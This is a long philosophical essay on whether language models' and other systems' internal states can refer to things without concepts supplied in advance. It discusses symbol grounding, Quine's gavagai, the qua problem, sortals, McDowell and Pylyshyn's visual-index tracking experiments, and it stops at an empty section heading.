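# Can an AI System's Internal States Refer to Things Without Concepts Supplied in Advance?

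## The question and the terms it needs

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols inside a system can have a meaning of their own, not just the meaning that people read into them. The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), illustrated it with a dictionary. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up the characters for "zebra" and finds the characters for "horse" and "stripes". Looking those up leads only to more characters the learner cannot read, so the learner never connects any of them to the things they refer to.

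Harnad gave two versions of the example. If Chinese is the learner's second language, the task is very hard but perhaps not hopeless, since codebreakers and decipherers of ancient scripts manage something like it. They already have a first language and know a good deal about the world, including what an ancient culture or an enemy government is likely to write about. If Chinese is to be the learner's first language, the learner starts with neither, and Harnad thought the task impossible. A footnote adds that the whole of Chinese literature, with every computer program and anything else that symbols can encode, would help no more than the dictionary. This was an aside in 1990, but it now fairly describes what a language model learns from.

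Harnad states the problem for symbol systems, which were the basis of cognitive science's prevailing theory of the mind for several decades. A symbol system consists of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, which explicit rules combine based only on their shapes. People can systematically interpret the tokens as standing for objects and states of affairs, but the rules don't use that interpretation. Harnad asks how the interpretation could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads", and how the tokens could be grounded in anything except more meaningless tokens. The words in a printed book have parasitic meaning because they depend on readers. Harnad doesn't require every useful machine to have intrinsic meaning. An automated dictionary can do its job without it, so the problem is one for theories of the mind and not for AI in general.

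A similar worry arises for systems that learn. Their internal states are patterns of activity that affect what they do, and some of these seem to be about dogs, cities or chess pieces. Philosophers use "reference" for the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing it is about. What makes a state refer to dogs rather than to wolves, furry things or the word "dog"? And can a state come to refer to dogs without someone or something already having the concept of a dog?

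### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Nobody writes rules about dogs or cities into it. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), text enters as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, and the network maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers. The vector is generic at first, but at each layer a mechanism called attention updates it with information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. This lets the model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". Finally, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Given "To be or not to", it might rank "be" highest.

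Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next token in a passage of real text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that followed and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. This often continues through trillions of words. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on sample prompts with good responses and on responses that people have ranked, so that it tends to give the kind of answer people prefer. Some philosophers think this later stage changes what the model's internal states are about.

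A network of this kind is not a symbol system in Harnad's sense, and Harnad thought neural networks were free of the grounding problem as long as they were not meant to be symbol systems. Its vectors are not arbitrary either, since tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. But those contexts are themselves text. A model could place "dog" near "puppy" and far from "uranium" purely from the text around each word, which leaves open what connects any of these vectors to dogs. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gave this version of the problem its name.

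Many current models take in more than text. Vision-language models map images and captions into a shared vector space, and AI agents combine a language model with search, memory and the ability to run code. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, in a 2026 post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, that models for robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are trained on images and language together with the robot's bodily states and records of its movements. Cameras and arms give a system more contact with the world, but they do not by themselves settle what its states are about, because an image reaches the network as pixel values, and the same question applies to those values as to words.

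### Reference, understanding and consciousness

Suppose a particular vector appears inside a model whenever the text is about Paris. We can ask whether the vector refers to Paris, whether the model understands anything about Paris, and whether the model is conscious. Evidence on one of these questions is not evidence on the others, though people often confuse them.

The visual system seems to offer a case of representation without understanding or experience. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges, and Coelho Mollo and Millière treat their responses as good candidates for representations of edges. Such representations can be wrong. In Kanizsa's triangle, a well-known illusion, the neurons may become active where there is no edge. Yet hardly anyone would say that one of these neurons understands what an edge is or has experiences of its own.

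Some of the confusion comes from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which Harnad used to introduce the grounding problem. Searle imagined following a program's rules to answer messages in Chinese well enough to pass for a Chinese speaker, without understanding a word. His argument is about understanding, whereas the grounding problem is about how a system's symbols come to mean anything, and Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that one can investigate this whether or not the system understands. Harnad also separated the problem from consciousness, allowing that a machine might sort, name and describe everything its symbols refer to and still lack subjective meaning.

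A philosopher could reject this separation and hold that only a being with experience can have states that refer. This may be right, but it does not follow from the meaning of "refer", so it needs its own argument.

### Concepts, and states that need none

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, but almost everything else about them is disputed. A workable definition of a concept is a reusable capacity to think of something as being of a kind or having a property. Someone who has the concept of a dog can think that Rex is a dog, that no dog is a reptile, or that there may be no dogs in Antarctica. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many theorists count a capacity as a concept only if it recombines freely with the thinker's other concepts, a requirement known as the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality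 constraint.

A state or relation is nonconceptual if a system can have it without possessing the concepts needed to describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* applies the idea to mental states that represent the world even though their bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify what they represent. Harnad's discussion of horses offers a possible example. A viewer who doesn't know what horses are can still tell two of them apart, and judge which of several are more alike, by comparing internal copies of the shapes they cast on the retina. Calling them horses requires the further ability to sort them reliably from mules and donkeys. It is less clear whether the internal copy already refers to the horse, and Harnad thought that it means the horse no more than a camera's image does.

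### Five kinds of grounding

The word "grounding" has several uses, and Coelho Mollo and Millière sort them into five.

- Referential grounding connects the word "dog", or the internal state that goes with it, to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to the system's own sensory and motor representations, such as a visual image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
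- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure that they both use "dog" for the same thing.
- Epistemic grounding connects the word to a store of information about dogs, such as a database.

Dictionary definitions lead only to more words, and only referential grounding gets out of that circle. A visual image of a dog is another representation, so something has to connect it to dogs. The same is true of a database entry and of the thoughts of the two speakers. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a partial exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow, but "dog" has to be connected to dogs. They also class Harnad's solution, which ties words to sensory representations, as sensorimotor grounding. Harnad might answer that sensory representations are causally connected to the objects that produce them. That would be a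 proposal about referential grounding, because it relies on the causal connection to link the representations to the objects. "Referential grounding" is only a name for whatever connects a state to the thing it represents, and the dispute is over what that connection is.

### Where concepts may already be present

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi imagine PERC, a robot built to Harnad's design, with a video camera and a neural network that searches its inputs for shared features. PERC is supposed to form categories such as "quadruped animal" from what the camera records. Taddeo and Floridi examine where that category comes from and find that PERC gets outside help at every stage.

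A system may have concepts built in from the start. One argument is that even a network that learns without supervision needs biases and feature detectors, supplied by a designer, to reach the desired output. The case is clearer for older AI programs such as SHRDLU, a 1968 program that moved virtual blocks in response to typed commands, because its code fixed what "red" and "block" corresponded to. It is debatable how closely a modern network's starting design resembles this, since a bias towards finding certain patterns is not obviously a concept.

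The concepts may also come from the people who supply the data. If PERC learns under supervision, the person who chooses its training examples and corrects its answers already knows what a quadruped is. Far more people supply a language model's data: writers of its training text, annotators who write sample responses and people who rank its answers. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude that these models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it, by exploiting content that people have already grounded. In their formal comparison of how a person and a model arrive at statements about the world, only the person's route includes an arrow for direct experience, which runs from the person to the world.

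The concept may instead belong to the interpreter who says what a state is about. Someone has to check whether the groups that PERC's network has found make sense, and may read "quadruped" into them. A similar problem arises in research on language models. To find out whether a model's internal states carry information about grammatical number, for example, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on sentences they have already sorted into singular and plural. The researchers supply the category, but that doesn't show that the state depends on it. A biologist needs the concept of an edge to report what a neuron in the visual cortex responds to, but animals' neurons responded to edges long before there were biologists. The danger is that the interpreter's label fits the state badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may track features of the world that match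 no human concept.

Taddeo and Floridi turn these suspicions into the strictest form of the demand, which they call the zero semantic commitment condition. A solution to the grounding problem may not assume that the system already has semantic resources, and it may not import them from an outside source that has them. The system may use its own capacities for computing, perceiving and learning, provided that these are not already semantic.

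All eight proposals they reviewed fail this condition, and Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that no proposal could meet it. But the condition applies to explanations of how meaning begins, so a system could violate it and still have states that refer. People learn most of their words from speakers who already know what the words mean, and nobody concludes that those words don't refer to anything.

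### Six positions

The main positions are not all direct rivals, because one of them is about understanding and the others mostly about reference or meaning.

- Picking something out already requires concepts, because contact with a dog is also contact with an animal, a furry surface and a left ear, and only a concept settles which of these a state is about.
- Causal contact comes before concepts, since perception can lock on to a thing and keep track of it before the system has any way to describe it.
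- Understanding requires acquaintance, a direct awareness of things that no amount of description can replace.
- Reference is inherited from human speakers, so that "Paris" in a model's output refers to Paris because it descends from people's uses of the name.
- Training gives internal states their referents, by selecting states for the information they carry about particular things in the world.
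- Relations among internal states are enough, because a state gets its meaning from its place in a network of other states.

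## The view that picking something out already requires concepts

On this view, nothing refers to a dog until someone has the concept of a dog, or at least of an animal or an object. A retina, a camera and a puddle all receive light from whatever is in front of them, but nobody thinks the puddle refers to the dog it reflects. Defenders of the view say the puddle lacks a concept to select one of the many things it is in contact with.

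Philosophers have defended this view with arguments about translation, naming, identity and knowledge. These arguments reach different conclusions, and some show at most that something has to narrow down the possible referents. A concept could do that, but perhaps so could the way a creature's eyes work.

### Quine's rabbits

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that nobody has translated. A speaker says "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist tries the word on other occasions, finds that the speaker agrees to it when, and only when, a rabbit is in view, and translates it as "rabbit".

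Quine accepted this as a translation of the whole utterance, which amounts to saying that a rabbit is there. But it doesn't follow that the word refers to rabbits. It might refer to rabbit stages, which are brief segments of a rabbit's life, or to undetached rabbit parts. It might name the single scattered object that all rabbits together make up, or the universal, rabbithood. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, so the speaker would agree and disagree on the same occasions whichever the word referred to. Pointing doesn't settle which, since anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of it and a part of it.

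The linguist could point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes would suggest that "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits, and a no that it refers to parts. But first the linguist has to know which local expression means "is the same as". If the expression used in the question actually means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker who is talking about parts will also say yes. Quine thought a translator could always keep an alternative reading of "gavagai" by adjusting the translation of "same", the plural and the articles to fit.

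As a case for concepts, the argument runs like this:

1. Rabbits differ from rabbit parts and rabbit stages in what counts as one of them, and as the same one again.
2. Pointing, and agreeing or disagreeing in response to what is in view, are the same for all three.
3. So a word or state whose only link to the world is pointing and response does not refer to rabbits rather than to parts or stages.
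4. Only a conceptual apparatus of sameness and number could make the difference.
5. So reference to rabbits requires that apparatus.

Quine did conclude that terms and reference are "local to our conceptual scheme". The argument is strong up to step 3 and applies just as well to a neural network. A vector that activates whenever a picture contains a rabbit also activates whenever the picture contains an undetached rabbit part.

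Step 4 is much weaker. If outward behaviour is the only evidence, giving the speaker a concept doesn't help, because we can still ask whether it is a concept of rabbits or of rabbit stages. (Hilary Putnam's permutation argument raises a similar doubt about whole systems of concepts, and it also bears on the view that relations among internal states are enough for reference.) If facts inside the speaker also count, Quine's argument doesn't show that those facts must be about concepts.

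Quine also thought that people learn to divide the world into objects only as they learn language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals*, Soja and colleagues' (1991) experiments with young children count against this, as do later results with other primates, though a more limited version of the claim has some support.

### One pointing at a dog

The qua problem arises for whoever first gives a word its reference, whereas Quine's linguist is trying to find out what somebody else's word refers to. Causal theories of reference, which Saul Kripke made popular, hold that a name starts with someone dubbing a thing they are in contact with. Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, calls the causal link between a speaker and the object the speaker perceives a "grounding". "Qua" is Latin for "as", and the problem is to explain what makes this a grounding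 in the object as one thing rather than as another. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, credits its name to Kim Sterelny, who worked on the problem with Devitt.

Suppose a teacher points to a dog called Rex in front of a robot with a camera, and says "dog". The robot stores the word together with the internal state that the camera's input produced. That state could refer to any of these:

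- Rex, if the word is a proper name.
- Rex during that one second.
- The side of Rex that faces the camera, or his left ear.
- Dogs.
- Mammals, vertebrates or pets, since Rex is a sample of each.
- The light that travels from Rex to the camera.
- The pattern on the camera's sensor.

More lessons would rule out some of these meanings. If the teacher uses the word for a second dog, it isn't Rex's name, and if the teacher withholds it from a pet cat, it doesn't mean mammals or pets. But every lesson with a dog also presents the facing side of a dog, one second of a dog's life and the kind of sensor pattern that dogs produce, so further lessons of the same sort will never show which of these the word means. In *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, Papic (2025) treats the last two items on the list as a separate problem, the distality problem. They are links in the causal chain between the dog and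 the internal state, and a causal theory has to provide a way to determine which link the state refers to.

The qua problem leads to concepts as follows:

1. If a state refers to dogs, some fact makes it refer to dogs and not to the other candidates.
2. The causal contact is with all the candidates at once.
3. So the contact is not that fact.
4. The only thing left to settle the matter is what the namer takes the thing to be, and taking it to be a dog or an animal requires a concept.
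5. So reference requires a concept.

A few philosophers reject step 2. Max Deutsch argues that someone who meets an elephant and says "I dub this an 'elephant'" does so because it is an elephant, not because it is grey or loud. In the same way, hot acid may break a glass beaker because it is hot, not because it is acidic. Papic replies that this still leaves more than one property. On the usual test, a property matters if the effect would not have happened without it. Being a mammal seems to pass, since an animal that was not a mammal would not have been an elephant either. Jutronić makes a similar objection to an earlier proposal by Richard Miller, pointing out that the namer in his kangaroo example meets a marsupial at the same moment.

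Devitt and Sterelny came to accept something like step 4. On their hybrid theory, as Jutronić describes it, whoever introduces a name must at some level think of the thing under a general category, such as "animal" or "material object". People who later learn the name from others don't need to do this. For example, most people long thought that whales were fish, but they still referred to whales.

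In Rex's case, the category "animal" rules out the sensor pattern, the light and the left ear. It doesn't settle whether the new word refers to dogs or to mammals, because both are kinds of animal. The category "dog" would settle this, but a namer who needed it would already have the concept that the word was meant to express. The namer could also be wrong about the category. Kripke thought we could discover that cats were not animals, and Papic takes this to show that our beliefs about cats don't help determine what "cat" refers to.

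The hybrid theory has a more serious difficulty, which Devitt and Sterelny recognised. If the concept of an animal makes "dog" refer to dogs, something has to make the concept of an animal refer to animals. If that is another concept, the same problem arises for it. So either some concepts refer without relying on earlier concepts, or none refers at all. Jerry Fodor's puzzle about how anyone could learn a new concept might suggest that the basic ones are innate, but an innate concept of an animal still needs something to connect it to animals. Steps 1 to 3 therefore establish that something has to narrow the candidates, but if step 4 applied to all reference, every concept would need an earlier one in order to refer.

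### The same one again

A related worry predates the term "qua problem". Peter Geach held that anyone who names a thing by pointing must also say what sort of thing it is, according to a footnote by Kripke that Papic quotes. On this view, someone naming Nixon has to say "that man", or the audience might think the name belongs to a nose or to a moment in Nixon's life.

"Man" is a sortal here, and it expresses a sortal concept, which determines what counts as one thing of its kind and when it is the same one again. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that the same pile of cards is one deck and fifty-two cards, so "how many?" has no answer until someone specifies what to count. "Red thing" doesn't determine what counts as one thing, because the top half of a red ball is also a red thing. Sortals can also determine which changes a thing survives. A puppy that grows up is no longer a puppy but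 is still the same dog. Melting a bronze statue destroys the statue but not the bronze.

P. F. Strawson brought the term back into philosophy in 1959 and argued that we refer to individual things by means of expressions tied to sortals. Geach held that sameness itself is relative to a sortal, so that something can be the same river as before but not the same water. David Wiggins rejected this, but he still held, as Leon Human explains in *Same Again?* (2015), that every statement of identity needs a covering concept. Together they suggest the following argument:

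1. To single out an object is to distinguish it from other things, which involves some grasp of what would count as the same one again.
2. What counts as the same one again depends on the kind of thing it is.
3. Only a sortal concept can supply that grasp.
4. So nobody can single out an object without a sortal concept that applies to it.

If this argument is sound, it shows that the thinker must have a concept, not just that something must narrow the candidates. Goodman (2012), in *Why and How Not to Be a Sortalist about Thought*, argues that this conclusion is false. Someone who sees a shape behind some leaves can wonder whether it is a statue or a person, and is then thinking about that particular thing. Two people can disagree over whether a small object in the grass is a terrified rabbit or a ball of wool. At most one of them has the right sortal, but they must be thinking about the same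 object or they would not be disagreeing.

A defender can reply that a mistaken sortal sometimes implies a correct one. A person who takes a dog for a cat is still right that it is an animal. But this reply doesn't work for someone who takes a statue for a man, because no sortal as specific as "animal" covers both. "Physical object" does, but many philosophers deny that it is a sortal, arguing that "how many objects are in this room?" has no definite answer. Another defence is that any sortal will do, right or wrong. But then it is hard to see how the sortal could pick out the object.

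Goodman accepts step 1 and sets aside step 2, a claim about objects, because part of the problem remains without it. We never see the far side of a statue, so something has to determine that our thought is about the whole statue and not its visible surface. Goodman objects to step 3. The thinker has to apply principles of sameness and difference, but perception could apply them without the thinker having a concept that states them.

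### Whether perception can narrow the candidates

The best evidence for this comes from infants. Goodman describes an experiment by Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues (1995) in which four-month-olds watched a stage with a gap between two screens. A rod came out from behind the left screen and went back. Then an identical rod came out from behind the right screen and went back, and nothing crossed the gap. When the experimenters took the screens away, the infants looked longer if there was only one rod, which suggests that they had expected two. When a rod did cross the gap, they looked equally long at one rod and at two.

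Fei Xu and Susan Carey (1996) showed infants a ball that came out from one side of a single screen and went back, and then a bottle that came out from the other side. When the screen lifted to reveal only one object, twelve-month-olds looked longer, but ten-month-olds did so only if they had first seen the ball and the bottle together. Infants therefore seem to keep count of objects by their positions and paths several months before they can use the difference between a ball and a bottle.

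Xu concludes that infants have the sortal concept "physical object". Goodman thinks the results show only that infants' perceptual systems are sensitive to where objects are and how they move. A concept can be used in many different thoughts, but infants' longer looking at a surprising outcome doesn't show that they can use "physical object" for anything except keeping track of what is in front of them. The infants matter to Goodman's case because the adults in the garden, who wonder what the shape is, have many other concepts to draw on.

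Raftopoulos and Müller (2006), in *Nonconceptual Demonstrative Reference*, go further: a perceiver who mentally picks out "that" need not have even the concept of an object. On their account, early vision opens an "object file" for each separate thing in a scene and keeps it open as the thing moves. The file can stay with one object while the perceiver misidentifies it and then corrects the mistake. They argue that reference has to begin in some such way, because connecting one conceptual representation to another does not connect either of them to the world. In *Deictic codes, demonstratives, and reference* (2002), they offered this as a step towards solving the grounding problem. Zenon Pylyshyn's visual indexes are a similar proposal, though they belong with the view that causal contact comes before concepts.

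Raftopoulos (2020), in *Object individuation by iconic content*, reports Fodor's objection that nonconceptual perception cannot single out objects because it consists of iconic representations, which are like pictures. A photograph of two dogs can be divided in any number of ways, and nothing in the photograph makes the division between the dogs the correct one. This is a good objection to the view that early vision produces only a picture. It has less force against object files, which are meant to mark separate objects in addition to any picture.

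Tracking helps with only some of the candidates on Rex's list. If vision follows whole objects by default, as Goodman argues, it can select Rex over his ear or his visible side. Tracking doesn't help select dogs over mammals, because even a system that tracks Rex perfectly is tracking both a dog and a mammal.

For kinds, Devitt and Sterelny suggested that an act of naming grounds a word in rabbits if it involves a perceptual state whose biological function is to represent rabbits. Dan Ryder's theory, which Jutronić summarises, explains how a state could represent horses rather than animals in general. On this theory, a brain cell learns to respond to features that occur together. Manes, hooves and neighing occur together in horses, while a looser set of features, such as moving without a push, occurs together in animals. The cell represents horses if the first set guided its learning, and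 animals if the second set did. What it represents therefore depends on its history and doesn't require the learner to have a concept.

However, such functions may not select the kinds that people have words for. Karen Neander, who also explains perceptual content by function, says that a frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, rather than a fly or frog food. Neander calls getting from such contents to the reference of human thought the "ramping-up problem", and offers only suggestions for solving it. Papic further objects to Penelope Maddy's earlier proposal that groups of neurons settle what a namer has named, because calling the neurons detectors of gold already assumes that they represent gold rather than something that looks exactly like it. The naturalist still has to solve these problems, but they don't support step 4 of the qua argument, because a concept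 of gold would have to meet the same objection.

### Sellars, McDowell and the Given

The remaining argument comes from the theory of knowledge. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea that knowledge rests on experiences that we simply have, without using any concepts, and that can nonetheless justify our beliefs. He called this the myth of the Given. One of his examples is a shop assistant who sells neckties under electric light that makes blue ties look green. To tell by looking that a tie is green, the assistant must know something about the conditions in which things look the colour they are. The simplest report of a colour thus draws on a whole group of concepts. His argument, in outline, is this:

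1. Whatever justifies a belief must be able to serve as a reason for it.
2. Only something with conceptual content can serve as a reason.
3. A bare encounter with a thing has no conceptual content.
4. So a bare encounter cannot justify a belief.

Many philosophers reject step 2 because they think an experience can be evidence for a belief even if the person lacks the concepts to describe it. Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about justification. A state could refer to a dog without giving anyone a reason to believe anything about dogs. In *Being and Being Known* (1960), Sellars himself described a robot whose wiring builds a "picture" of its surroundings through a correspondence between its internal states and the things around it. He distinguished this relation from meaning, but he did not think it needed concepts.

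In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell connected reference to justification by arguing that a thought is about the world only if it is answerable to the world, meaning that how things are determines whether the thinker is right to think it. For thoughts about what we perceive, this requires experience to give us reasons for our beliefs. If experience only caused them, it would excuse them without justifying them. McDowell compares this to a tornado dropping someone in a place she is banned from. She is not to blame for being there, but that doesn't make it right for her to be there. He concludes that beliefs with only a causal link to the world would not be answerable to it and so would not be about it. On his view, experience must therefore involve concepts from the start.

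Gareth Evans had objected that we can see far more shades of colour than we have concepts for. McDowell answers that a person looking at a sample can form the concept "that shade" on the spot. But the sample also has a shape, a texture and an edge, and something has to make the new concept a concept of the shade rather than of one of these. This is the qua problem again, and appealing to the new concept can't solve it, because that concept doesn't exist until something has picked out the shade.

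McDowell later weakened his requirement in *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008). He allowed that an expert who recognises a bird as a cardinal and a novice who does not may have experiences with the same content. Both see something with a certain shape, size and position, and the expert applies the concept of a cardinal only when making a judgement. He still held that the experience draws on conceptual capacities, but much less specific ones than the sortals of the identity argument.

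McDowell's argument is the strongest reason to think that a thinker must have concepts, but it concerns thinkers who can ask whether their beliefs are justified and does not extend to every internal state. McDowell accepts that psychologists have good reason to assign content to states inside a creature, regardless of which concepts the creature has. A state can also be wrong without being answerable to reasons. For example, neurons in the visual cortex may respond to Kanizsa's triangle by signaling an edge that isn't there, which is an error but not a belief held on poor evidence.

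## The view that causal contact comes before concepts

A person on a beach can look at one grain of sand and think "that one", even if they couldn't describe how it differs from the grains around it. On this view, reference begins with this kind of contact. The perceiver locks on to a thing and follows it, and only afterwards finds out what it is. The main support for the view comes from research on how people track moving objects. Raftopoulos and Müller have used this research to propose an answer to the grounding problem.

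### Pointers in early vision

*Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* (Pylyshyn, 2001) argues that because people take in a scene a little at a time, the visual system has to match each new observation to the right thing. Suppose someone looking at a line drawing of a cube notices that one corner is a right angle. The visual system has to add this to its record of that corner and not of another. In a geometry book each corner has a letter, but most things in the world have no labels. A description such as "the leftmost corner" may not identify the right one, because several things may fit the same description, and a thing may move or change after the system has described it. Action raises the same problem, because a person can reach only for a particular red thing, not for "something red".

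Pylyshyn's solution is the visual index, an internal pointer that does the work of the letters in the book. It operates in four steps:

1. Early vision, the automatic first stage of seeing, splits the scene into clusters of features. Most clusters correspond to separate things in the world.
2. The clusters compete for a pool of about four or five indexes. Something that has just appeared is likely to get one.
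3. An index stays with its object while the object moves and while its colour or shape changes.
4. Only then can the rest of the mind look up the object's properties. It can check whether this one is red or whether those three lie in a line, and it can direct the eyes or a hand towards any of them.

None of this requires sophisticated machinery. In one design, a simple network sends its pointer to the most active spot on a map of the visual field. The network also raises activity just around that spot, so the pointer moves along when the object does. (The binding indexes that researchers look for in neural networks are a related idea.)

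Pylyshyn calls this reference without description. The phrase "the brown dog by the gate" picks out whatever fits it, whereas "this" picks out the thing in front of the speaker, whatever its properties. An index works like "this". Some of an object's properties, such as its sudden appearance, cause it to get an index, but the system doesn't record those properties and then search for whatever has them.

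It follows that an index can't misrepresent its object, because it doesn't represent the object as anything. It can still refer to the object, just as a name can refer to something without being true or false on its own. A critic might object that representations are supposed to be capable of error. But mistakes become possible when someone uses a name to say something, and in the same way the visual system can be wrong when it represents an indexed object as red.

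### Tracking identical objects

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, tested the theory by asking seven students to follow between one and five of ten identical white crosses on a screen. The targets flashed for ten seconds, and then all ten crosses moved about at random for 7 to 15 seconds. The students kept their eyes on a central square and pressed a key if a target briefly turned into a solid square, but not if another cross did. Since the crosses looked the same, the students could tell which were targets only by having followed them. With five targets, they were still right 85.6% of the time.

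The subjects in the first experiment might have tracked the targets with a single spotlight of attention, by remembering where each one was, visiting them in turn and updating their positions. The second experiment was meant to make this strategy fail. Eleven students tracked four targets among four other crosses, which moved faster, changed course every 100 to 150 milliseconds and stayed close together. Pylyshyn and Storm then simulated the spotlight strategy on the paths the crosses had taken. Even at the fastest reported speed of attention, it would have succeeded less than 20% of the time, and they estimated that no such strategy could succeed more than about 40% of the time. The students correctly identified 87% of the flashes on targets.

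This is strong evidence against a spotlight that sweeps across the space between targets, though a spotlight that could jump directly from one target to another would do better. Pylyshyn also concedes that the visual system might record the locations of all the targets in parallel. This second possibility matters more for the philosophical question, because a recorded location could serve as a description of its target.

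Viewers seem to know little about the things they are tracking. In experiments that Pylyshyn describes, they failed to notice when a target changed colour or shape while it was hidden or during a brief blank. His later paper, *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* (2004), reports experiments in which each target had an identity, such as a number or a starting place. Viewers could say which items were targets but were poor at recalling which target was which. The failure to notice changes fits the theory well, but the poor recall is harder for it to explain, because if each target had its own pointer, a number attached to that pointer should have stayed with the target.

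Another experiment suggests that indexes give direct access to their objects. Burkell and Pylyshyn showed people eleven X's and then added three to five more. A moment later every X lost one of its strokes and changed colour, and people had to find a particular line, such as a green one that leaned left. When the target was among the added items, people searched only those. Placing the added items further apart did not increase the search time per item, although it should have if people had needed to scan the screen for them.

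More recent work has revised this account. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, found that people could follow up to eight objects if they moved slowly, but only one at very high speeds, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed pool of four or five pointers. Holcombe (2023), in *Attending to Moving Objects*, concludes that the left and right halves of the visual field each have their own limit, and that people keep track of positions better than of colours and shapes. But *Tracking by location and features* reports that colour affected tracking when information about position and motion was unreliable, even when viewers were told to ignore it.

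The number of pointers makes little difference to the philosophical claim. The effect of colour counts against the idea that tracking uses only position and motion, but it doesn't show that viewers apply the concept of red. Colour could help keep a pointer in place causally, just as sudden movement does.

### Object files and the grounding problem

The argument that Raftopoulos and Müller gave in 2002 for starting without concepts can be set out as follows:

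1. Some of our concepts refer to things in the world.
2. Connecting one representation to another doesn't explain this, because the same question arises about the second representation.
3. So some representations must be connected to the world by something that is not a further representation, and a causal process is the most plausible candidate.
4. If that process used concepts, it would depend on representations whose own reference was still unexplained.
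5. So reference must begin with a causal process that works from the bottom up, from the world to the mind, without using concepts.

The process they propose is opening an object file, an idea they take from the psychologists Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs. In the psychologists' experiments, a letter appeared briefly inside a box, and then the box moved. Seeing the letter affected how people later responded to it, and this effect moved with the box instead of staying where the letter had been. The visual system seemed to keep a record, or object file, for each box. An index is like the address of such a record before the record contains anything.

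Raftopoulos and Müller distinguish individuating an object, which is treating it as one separate thing that persists over time, from identifying it, which is recognising it as, say, a house. Two identical red squares can't be told apart by colour or shape, but they are in different places and may move along different paths. This is enough for the visual system to open a file for each square, and details of shape and colour can be added later. Someone who couldn't identify the house could still answer "What are you looking at?" by pointing.

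The philosopher John Campbell held instead that conscious attention to a place fixes what "that" refers to, by binding together the features there. Raftopoulos and Müller (2006) reverse this order, holding that vision first singles out an object and then assigns features to it. They also argue that the kind of conscious attention Campbell requires already involves concepts, which would bring the grounding problem back. Referring to an object may require some experience of it, but not the kind of awareness that lets a person report what it is.

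The argument is convincing up to step 3. Step 4 shows that the connection to the world can't depend on ungrounded concepts, but the internal state it connects to the world could still be a concept. A person's concept of a dog might have its own causal link to dogs, through a history of learning or through other speakers, without an object file coming first. Object files are therefore one way for reference to begin, but the argument doesn't show that they are the only way.

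### The rabbit, the light and the retina

When someone tracks a rabbit, the index might refer to the rabbit, to the light or to the cluster of activity on the retina. This is the distality problem, and the theory's own wording makes it worse. In 1988, Pylyshyn and Storm described an index as pointing to a feature on the retina. In *The Empirical Case for Bare Demonstratives in Vision*, Pylyshyn says instead that it refers to a "primitive visible object", but adds that such objects are mind-dependent. Such an object is the same object from one moment to the next only because the index stays with it.

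This definition doesn't fit the tracking experiments very well. Suppose a viewer's index slips from a target to another cross that passes close by. The experimenter marks the answer wrong because the index is now on a different cross. But if whatever the index stays with counts as the same object, the index can't have slipped. The slip counts as a mistake only if we measure it against the crosses on the screen.

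Raftopoulos and Müller respond to Quine's suggestion that "gavagai" might refer to undetached rabbit parts. They argue that early vision joins neighbouring elements and treats whatever moves rigidly together as a single thing, so it opens one object file for the rabbit and none for its parts. This is a good reason to think that the file concerns the whole animal. They also conclude that the word means "rabbit", but tracking can't determine whether it means "rabbit" or "animal", just as it can't determine whether a word means "dog" or "mammal".

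To explain why vision refers to an object rather than to the light or the retina, Raftopoulos and Müller use an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A thermostat with a metal strip that bends in the heat may be responding to the temperature of the room or only to the bend in the strip. If it also has a column of mercury, the two causal routes meet at the room's temperature, so that seems to be what it responds to. Robert Brandom objected that it might just as well be responding to the state "bent strip or raised mercury". He concluded that causes can't settle what it responds to without the inferences that a language user draws. Raftopoulos and Müller answer that vision doesn't need such inferences because its segmentation processes index objects out in the world, but Brandom's objection calls into question whether they do.

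The tracking experiments provide a better reply. In *Tracking Items Through Occlusion*, Scholl and Pylyshyn (1999) studied what happens when targets briefly disappear. Pylyshyn reports that viewers kept tracking an item that vanished gradually along an edge and reappeared the same way, as if it had passed behind a screen. They did much worse if it shrank to a point and grew again, or if it blinked out. While an item is hidden, no cluster on the retina corresponds to it, so the index can't refer to whichever cluster is there at the time.

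A critic could still say that the index refers to the whole series of clusters, including the gaps. A defender could reply that tracking evolved to help animals act on things around them, not on patterns in their own eyes. That may well be right, but the reply explains reference by what the mechanism is for, which goes beyond causal contact.

### Whether the rules amount to a concept of an object

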